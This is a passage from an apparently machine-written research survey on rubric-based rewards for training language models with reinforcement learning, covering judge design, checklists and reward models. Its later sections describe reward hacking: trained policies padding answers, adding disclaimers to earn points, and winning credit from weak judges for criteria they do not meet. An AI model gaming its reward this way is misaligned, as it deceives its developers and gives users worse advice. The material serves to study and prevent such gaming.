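A single overall mark beat the weighted sum by 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics and by 2.1 with GPT-4o's. Gunjal and colleagues think this is because the judge balances the criteria better for each question than fixed weights do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes holistic judgements, which give one overall verdict, from atomic ones, which ask a yes-or-no question about each small requirement. Gunjal and colleagues' best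 reward combined atomic criteria with a holistic verdict. A judge that gives one overall mark can give part credit for a half-explained point, which a yes-or-no verdict can't, but a developer no longer knows how much the judge took off for bad advice.

With the weighted sum, o3-mini's question-specific rubrics led to a HealthBench score less than a point above the generic checklist's, so specificity isn't sufficient either. Changing the details of the rubric had fairly small effects. The full rubric gave 37.2 per cent, compared with 37.6 without the weights and 38.4 without the pitfalls, and these differences are within the noise. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 35.6. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to foresee the mistakes another model will make, so its pitfalls add little. The wording problem with pitfalls might also have contributed.

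HealthBench is a set of question-specific checklists, so it probably favours policies trained on similar checklists, much as ProxyQA favoured ProxyReward. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this bias, but the evidence from it is weak, because the best rubric reward leads the general score by 4.5 points and its own results varied by 4.1. The preprint reported largest gains over the general score of 28 per cent on HealthBench and 13 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Gunjal and colleagues give 31 and 7 per cent in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. Neither benchmark measures what share of the claims in a long answer are true.

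### What rubrics do for weaker judges

A judge that knows little medicine should benefit most from a rubric. To test this, Gunjal and colleagues had o3 write worse versions of clinician-approved answers to HealthBench questions, for example by removing a dose or a safety warning or by adding outdated advice. After people screened the pairs, o3-mini and judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters rated both answers in each pair from 1 to 10.

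Judges of every size more often rated the approved answer higher when they had a rubric. The smallest judges gained most, narrowing their gap with the largest. Rubrics written without reference answers also helped, but less. The approved answers were probably the reference answers too. If so, a rubric written from a reference could list the dose that o3 had removed, which would make the test easier than judging a policy's answers. The rubrics written without references give the fairer comparison.

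Gunjal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with four different judges. The table shows how the trained policies scored on a medical test.

| Judge | General score | Whole rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | +2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | +0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | +4.7 |

The smallest judge gained most here too. But the gains with the two middle judges are within the noise, so the claim that rubrics produce stronger policies at every judge size goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Better ranking of clearly good and clearly damaged answers doesn't always carry over to training, where the judge has to rank sixteen answers from the same model, and those answers may differ only slightly.

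### When the same criteria serve every question

Researchers had split the single quality score into parts before rubrics became common. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark faults in long answers, then trained one reward model for irrelevant or repetitive text, one for factual errors and one for missing information. The policy's reward was a weighted combination of the three models' scores, so a developer could change how much each kind of fault counted. Training with this reward produced better answers than training with a single reward model based on overall preferences, even though the three kinds of fault were the same for every question.

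Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, went further and argued that shared criteria can work as well as question-specific ones if the policy meets them one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with 13 criteria that applied to every conversation. Training began with one criterion and added another every 50 steps. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compared the answers in pairs under each active criterion, and each win counted towards the reward, as in RRC. If *k* criteria are active and the answer beats a share *v<sub>m</sub>* of the others under criterion *m*, the reward is

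$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_k + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} v_m$$

The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five active criteria each older one gets an eighth. The first criterion has all the weight until a second is added. This weighting makes it easier for the policy to learn what raised its reward, because a single criterion accounts for most of the difference in reward between answers.

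| Reward | Gain on all of HealthBench | Gain on the consensus subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria, all at once | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Question-specific criteria | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Fixed criteria in stages, answers scored singly | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Fixed criteria in stages, answers compared in pairs | 14.6% | 25.4% |

The consensus subset contains only criteria that several medical professionals had validated. Applied all at once, the fixed criteria did worse than question-specific ones, as Gunjal and colleagues would predict. Applied in stages, they matched the question-specific criteria on the full benchmark and did far better on the consensus subset. So using the same criteria for every question isn't always the problem. Adding 13 verdicts into one number seems to have hidden much of what the model could have learned from the fixed criteria.

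But these 13 criteria are much less general than "rate accuracy and helpfulness". Motwani and colleagues constructed them from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they describe what this benchmark rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) orders criteria from general to specific, starting with principles for all inputs, followed by criteria for a domain and then criteria for a single question. The 13 medical criteria are domain criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues' four generic ones are close to principles for all inputs. The two experiments are consistent if criteria must be specific enough to distinguish good answers from bad ones in their field but need not be written for each question.

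In creative writing, comparing answers in pairs made more difference than adding criteria in stages. Motwani and colleagues tested stories on FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 judged how often the trained model beat the untrained one. With fixed criteria applied all at once, the trained model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons if its stories had been scored singly during training and 69.6 per cent if they had been compared in pairs. Combining pairs with criteria added in stages raised this to 73.9 per cent, while adding criteria in stages and scoring stories singly gave 55.7 per cent. Three professional annotators, who judged 500 pairs each, preferred the fully trained model's stories 70.5 per cent of the time. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can give a sensible absolute mark for whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but not for whether a plot is clear.

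They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. The score on the chosen criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Rewarding one narrow quality for too long caused this reversal, so they kept adding criteria.

The method needs 364 verdicts per question to compare every pair of eight answers once under each of 13 criteria. The reward that uses a whole question-specific rubric needs only eight marks, one per answer.

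### Checklists against trained reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues made the strongest claim for checklists in the title of their 2025 paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*. Shan and Shao describe its method as writing a checklist for each instruction, adding up the weighted items and training with DPO. Chen, Han and colleagues cite it for the view that independently checkable items consistently beat reward models that give a single score.

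In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found otherwise. They trained plain Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 10,000 open-ended instructions. One reward followed Gunjal and colleagues' approach, with GPT-4o-mini checking answers against a checklist. Another came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The table shows the average score on five tests of open-ended answers and the score on MMLU, a knowledge test.

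| Reward | 3B model: open-ended | 7B model: open-ended | 3B model: MMLU | 7B model: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 66.8 | 74.2 |
| Random numbers | 11.0 | 12.6 | 66.9 | 74.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 67.1 | 74.8 |
| Checklist judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 65.5 | 73.6 |
| Keywords from reference answers | 31.1 | 39.8 | 67.9 | 75.7 |

The checklist judge and the reward model tied on open-ended answers, and the checklist judge was slightly behind on knowledge. The reward model did better on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge decides which of two answers is better overall. The checklist judge did better on IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows exact instructions, by 2.6 points with the 3B model and 0.7 with the 7B model. The pattern is small, but each reward tended to do better on the tests that resemble it. A developer would probably overrate checklists by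 testing only on HealthBench and underrate them by testing only on Arena-Hard.

The keyword reward beat both without using a judge during training. GPT-4o-mini first lists the key points a good answer must contain, then picks short keywords for each from the reference answers. During training, a program finds these keywords in the policy's answer and compares their order with the reference. If the reference has the keywords *K<sup>m</sup><sub>z</sub>* for key point *m*, and the answer has *K<sup>m</sup><sub>y</sub>*, the content reward over *M* key points is

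$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K^m_z,\,K^m_y)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K^m_z),\,\text{len}(K^m_y)\big)}$$

Here LCS is the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, not necessarily next to each other. Suppose the reference explains staling with the keywords "starch", "crystals" and "cools", and an answer uses only "starch" and "cools", in that order. The longest shared sequence has two keywords and the longer list has three, so the answer earns two thirds for that point. Small programs also score style by comparing features such as length and formatting with the reference, which discourages padding. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

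The program doesn't check meaning, so an answer claiming that bread goes stale for reasons *unrelated* to starch forming crystals as it cools would earn full marks for the point. Jiang and colleagues' results are still a useful test of whether applying the same standard to every question matters, because the keyword reward is question-specific, itemised and entirely mechanical, and it did better than a learned overall score. Their random-number reward also shows that GRPO training without a useful signal explains little of the improvement.

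### Criteria for long documents

A request for a story or a report has more possible good answers than a medical question does. *ACE-RL*, a method for training models on long writing tasks, turns each request into a list of specific requirements and rewards a text for meeting them. For example, a request for a grant proposal might produce requirements about the budget, the intended readers and the order of the sections. These are easier to check than overall quality, but most of them concern what the text contains and how it is arranged, so a proposal that includes an invented statistic can still satisfy them all.

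Someone who writes a rubric for research reports before training has to guess what a good report will contain. The policy may later find relevant sources that the rubric writer never saw, or start making mistakes that no criterion covers. DR Tulu, a model trained to search for sources and write long reports, uses rubrics that change during training. In Shan and Shao's classification, its criteria, their weights and the way they apply to each question all evolve with the policy. The changes are meant to keep the criteria able to distinguish between the policy's current answers, since a criterion that every answer meets no longer affects GRPO.

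Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy develop together, a feedback loop can move the criteria away from what people want. A rubric writer that uses the policy's reports to find useful distinctions may pick up on differences unrelated to quality, such as longer lists of sources. The next round of training would then reward those differences.

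## Where an overall judgement sees what a checklist misses

A rubric that changes during training can drift away from what people want, but with a fixed rubric, the policy can learn to earn points without writing better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI distinguish two causes of reward hacking. The judge may mark criteria as met when they aren't, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something that matters.

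### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics but played no part in the training. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science, and most of its mistakes were marking unmet criteria as met.

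The researchers tested 300 questions per subject every 25 training steps. At each test they looked only at the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous test, and worked out what share of them the panel rejected. They called this the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it, and *J* is 1 if all three panel models mark it as unmet. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30 per cent. A criterion that only two of the three models reject doesn't count as exploited, so the rate probably understates the problem.

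With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate climbed from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The policy writes a fresh answer at each test, so some new credits appear by chance, and the climb is more informative than the starting level. Part of the climb may come from the policy running out of criteria it can genuinely learn to meet. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar climb of about 25 points with GPT-4o-mini in medicine.

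The medical policies' scores on HealthBench also diverged. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why each of 53,447 credits given by a judge was wrong, then sorted the descriptions into three kinds. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related but different point. For example, a judge might credit "explains that starch crystals form faster in the fridge" to an answer that only mentions starch crystals. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both.

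### The same answers judged without the rubric

A stronger judge reduced one kind of reward hacking, so the researchers tested whether the answers had become better overall. They compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the policy before training. The panel judged 500 pairs of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4 per cent. (A table that leaves out ties gives about 86 and 82 per cent.)

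For the comparison without a rubric, the three models also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

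These ratings are general quality scores because they use the same headings for every question. The rubric used to train the policy was specific to each question, and a strong judge applied it, yet a general score showed a loss that the rubric scores did not.

The fall in factual correctness reflects the number of wrong claims per answer, not the share of claims that are wrong. An answer gets 5 for one or two wrong claims, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so with the same error rate it would contain nearly three times as many errors and get a lower mark. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted claims at several points in training. As answers to a question met more of the criteria asking for content, they contained more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01).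 The policy therefore made more false medical claims, but the experiment doesn't establish that its claims became less reliable on average.

The researchers trace the loss to what the rubrics reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions into presence criteria, which require something to appear in the answer, and absence criteria, which require the answer to be free of something, such as false statements. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or go off topic.

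During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6 per cent of presence criteria to meeting 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. This resembles the earlier model of a policy choosing claims when the penalty for false claims is near zero. In that case, even a perfect judge doesn't improve accuracy.

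The overall rating fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 instead of 1.02, and the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained policy on about 57 per cent of questions, excluding ties. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's larger share of absence criteria. That can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, since the policy had trained on the same RubricHub criteria either way. It seems likelier that the effects were smaller because the policy's answers to HealthBench questions became only 1.7 times as long.

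The result also rests on one training run per setting. Still, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell in all four runs, and it fell less with a stronger judge. The drop shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and attributed it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, with a model from ByteDance's Doubao family as the judge and three runs per reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the policies' answers to HealthBench questions two scores, which the paper calls coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses each question's full list of criteria. Appropriateness uses only criteria that physicians agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person.

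Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters. The two physician criteria for this message are a clear, calm referral and advice that depends on the baby's situation, and the reply met neither.

The researchers call the cause compensation. When the reward is a sum, each criterion adds a fixed share, whatever else the answer gets right. Suppose a question about chest pain has ten equally weighted criteria, one for telling the person to call an ambulance and nine for ordinary advice such as rest and fluids. An answer that meets all nine of the ordinary criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 0.9. One that mentions the ambulance and meets five of the others scores 0.6, so GRPO would favour the first.

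The policy can also raise its reward faster by improving on easy criteria. If it can raise its chance of mentioning fluids from 0.3 to 0.9, its expected score rises by 0.06, compared with 0.01 if it can raise its chance of getting the urgent decision right only from 0.3 to 0.4.

A developer can measure this incentive before training. The researchers edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. The table compares four ways of turning the same criteria into a reward.

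| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, wording unchanged | ProRubric | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing shouldn't change the reward, so changes of about a point are probably noise. By that standard, the weighted sum increases when a name is added and doesn't fall for bad advice. But none of the four rewards falls much when the key recommendation is deleted, which is the failure central to the paper's argument.

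### Groups of criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the paper's alternative, sorts each checklist into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and group *k* has the criteria *I<sub>k</sub>* with total weight *W<sub>k</sub>*, the reward is

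$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Because the terms in a group are multiplied, meeting one criterion adds little to the reward unless the answer is likely to meet the rest. In a group of three, if two criteria are each met half the time, independently of each other, an improvement on the third adds a quarter as much as it would if those two were always met. Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence naming something that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. In practice, a model rewrites the group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict on it.

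One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), medical tests (36) and clear communication (20). The score is still a weighted sum, so an answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three scores 174/233, or 0.75. Grouping can also be harsh. An answer fails the emergency group if it leaves out advice not to eat or drink, so one that sends the person to hospital without that advice gets the same zero for the group as one that says the injuries can wait.

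The table shows how the 4B policies did after medical training with different rewards.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
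| Groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric plus a criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

The judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. This did as well as ProRubric without any regrouping. With an 8B policy it reached 47.6 on appropriateness, against 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that one mark over a whole rubric beat the sum. So an overall mark can be a better reward than separate ones, as long as the judge is given the question's own criteria.

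None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its starting level. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model nearly did (53.6 with ProRubric), but the policy then learned little, and coverage reached only 28.4. The same model reached 66.3 on appropriateness after training to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and its HealthBench score about matched ProRubric's. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because the imitating policy learned from finished answers instead of its own attempts, but it does suggest that choosing examples with a rubric is safer than training a policy on rubric rewards for hundreds of steps.

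Training on question-specific criteria does not always lower this kind of score, either. When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B that way, its results on HealthBench's consensus criteria improved. But they trained on HealthBench itself, so their criteria were closer to the test than RubricHub's were.

### Missing penalties or adding up

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out penalties, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames adding up the criterion scores and argues that its experiments change the size of the loss without changing any criterion. Its results support both explanations. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of those points, and using one overall score recovered 10.7. But keeping the sum and adding one criterion, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person,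 recovered 8.2, almost as much as grouping. That criterion works much like a missing penalty.

Combining the two changes recovered 17 to 18 points, so they seem to fix partly different faults. About ten points remain unexplained. The added criterion had an advantage because it requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria in the test, so the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric. ProRubric itself combines the two remedies, because a failure clause is a penalty that extra content can't offset within its group. Removing the clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points.

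Including small penalties in the sum had no effect. The version that tripled the weight of critical criteria also removed the reward for formatting and subtracted points for needless tests, and it ended at 25.3. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting and adding negative criteria as next steps but tried neither, so the two explanations haven't been directly tested against each other on their policies.

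A penalty also works only if the judge applies it. In *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash judge 100 invented chatbot replies. The model identified 14 of the 20 replies that were too short but only 2 of the 14 that were too long, so a criterion against padding would probably have little effect with that judge.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to the sum for another reason. Two answers can earn the same total by meeting different criteria, even if one of them met a much harder criterion. They use a model from educational testing, in which criterion *j* has a difficulty *b<sub>j</sub>* and a discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>*, which is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality *z* meets the criterion with probability

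$$P = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points over the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets with one run per condition.

This measure counts the rubric's criteria, so it can't detect damage that the rubric doesn't cover. The method also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. Padding breaks that assumption, because a padded answer meets more of the easy criteria without being better.

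### Length

The trained answers in both studies were much longer than the untrained ones, which may have made them less appropriate. The ProRubric paper tested this by halving the maximum length, which shortened answers by 42 per cent but raised appropriateness by only about a point. ProRubric's own answers were longer than the shortened ones and did much better, so length alone doesn't determine appropriateness. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained policy's, so the test doesn't rule out harm from going past some shorter length.

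The paper also notes that recent evaluations of leading models now penalise longer answers on HealthBench, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on clinicians' real chats. This gives developers chasing a high score less reason to pad answers, but the result with the halved limit suggests that a length penalty alone wouldn't make a policy state the urgent advice clearly.

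Rubric training can make answers shorter. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow detailed instructions, using expert-written checklists with about seven criteria each and Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. On 81 validation prompts, the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the average answer shrank by about a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. Many of the gains were in style, phrasing and format, which a model can improve without adding content.

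This is a small result. The researchers reported the checkpoint that scored highest of ten on those same prompts, and by step 45 the score had fallen to 0.629. Answer length had no clear trend over the whole run. When they generated fresh answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance. Still, the result shows that a higher rubric score and a shorter answer can go together.

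### The contrary result in writing

ProRubric repeated its comparison in four areas, training a separate 4B policy for each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked 200 answers per area on four fixed criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user, contains only useful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. Two models also compared the weighted-sum policy's answers with the untrained policy's, without seeing a rubric. The last two rows of the table give the share of decided comparisons that the *untrained* policy won.

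| | Medicine | Science | Dialogue | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | −28.9 | −11.2 | −7.1 | +16.0 |
| Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | −15.6 | −3.7 | −0.3 | +24.3 |
| Untrained policy preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.7% | 1.2% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Untrained policy preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | 93.6% | 90.3% | 44.9% | 1.4% |

Adding up criteria doesn't always do harm. In writing, the weighted sum improved appropriateness, and both judges preferred the trained policy almost every time. The researchers expected harm where a policy can earn points by naming things, and naming an item earned almost nothing in writing. But it earned nothing in science either, where appropriateness fell. In writing, the sum also strongly rewarded unrequested material (+18.9 points, against +17.9 in dialogue), and in the edit test such material made answers more repetitive.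 The researchers leave the result unexplained. Extra material may do less harm in stories and essays than in a medical answer, where it can bury the advice.

### Auditing and optimising

Earlier experiments found that general scores made weaker rewards than question-specific criteria, but in these two studies overall judgements detected damage that the question-specific criteria missed. The two studies used the overall judgements to audit finished answers, not as rewards. Training pushes a policy towards answers that its reward overrates. An audit's errors do less harm because the policy hasn't been trained to exploit them.

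The ProRubric researchers had a second Doubao model, from the same family as the training judge, mark the answers on appropriateness. Training with the weighted sum lowered its scores by 8.2 points, compared with 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge. The share of all physician criteria on which the Doubao model passed an answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it rose from 27.5 per cent before training to 44 to 46 per cent after. The policy seems to have learned to satisfy that family of models in particular, and a developer who audited with another model from the training judge's family would have missed most of the loss.

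Neither study trained a policy on the judge without a rubric, so neither shows what that would do. Li and colleagues' run with a general reward model gives some idea, because people rated the resulting answers well below the untrained policy's. GPT-4 had no part in that reward but still rated the answers favorably, so a model used to check answers can make the same mistakes as the reward model.

A developer can also make an audit less reliable without training on it directly, by using one judge to pick the best of many checkpoints or runs. This is a mild form of optimisation, like best-of-*n* sampling. Rao and Callison-Burch picked their best checkpoint this way, and the gain shrank when they changed both the answers and the judge.

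Mahmoud and colleagues propose an audit that uses no other model. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The average difference per token, which they call the self-internalization gap, narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward peaked only at the end, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop.

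In the same test, the panel gave the untrained medical policy's answers 0.75 out of 1 when the policy could see the rubric, compared with 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The untrained policy could meet most of the criteria once it knew what they were, so it had far more trouble guessing the criteria than meeting them.

### Is the overall judge right?

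The judges without a rubric are also language models, so their verdicts may reflect their own habits or instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told theirs to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter one that is fully accurate. Judges following that instruction will tend to mark down a policy whose answers have nearly tripled in length. But language models usually favour longer answers, so that bias is less likely to explain a preference for the shorter ones.

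The researchers checked the panel against medical and science experts only on whether an answer met a single criterion. On that task, the panel agreed with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another. No expert compared the answers in each pair as a whole, and the reversal depends on that comparison.

The science column in the table above shows how much the choice of judge can matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 comparisons and the untrained one in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy in 151 and the trained one in 15, and tied or contradicted itself on the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's separate marks on the same kind of question show why the overall verdict might go either way. It marked the trained policy's answers as more complete but almost always padded, and apparently gave completeness more weight when it had to choose. Someone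 preparing a literature review might agree with that choice, but someone who wants one fact probably wouldn't.

The case for the overall judge is strongest in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues' three panel models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna all preferred the untrained policy, and the score on physician-written criteria also fell sharply. Those criteria reflect what doctors consider important, but a language model decided whether each answer met them. The ProRubric researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's decisions with about 61,000 physician labels. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, against an average of 0.65 among physicians, but on complex responses the figures were 0.45 and 0.57.
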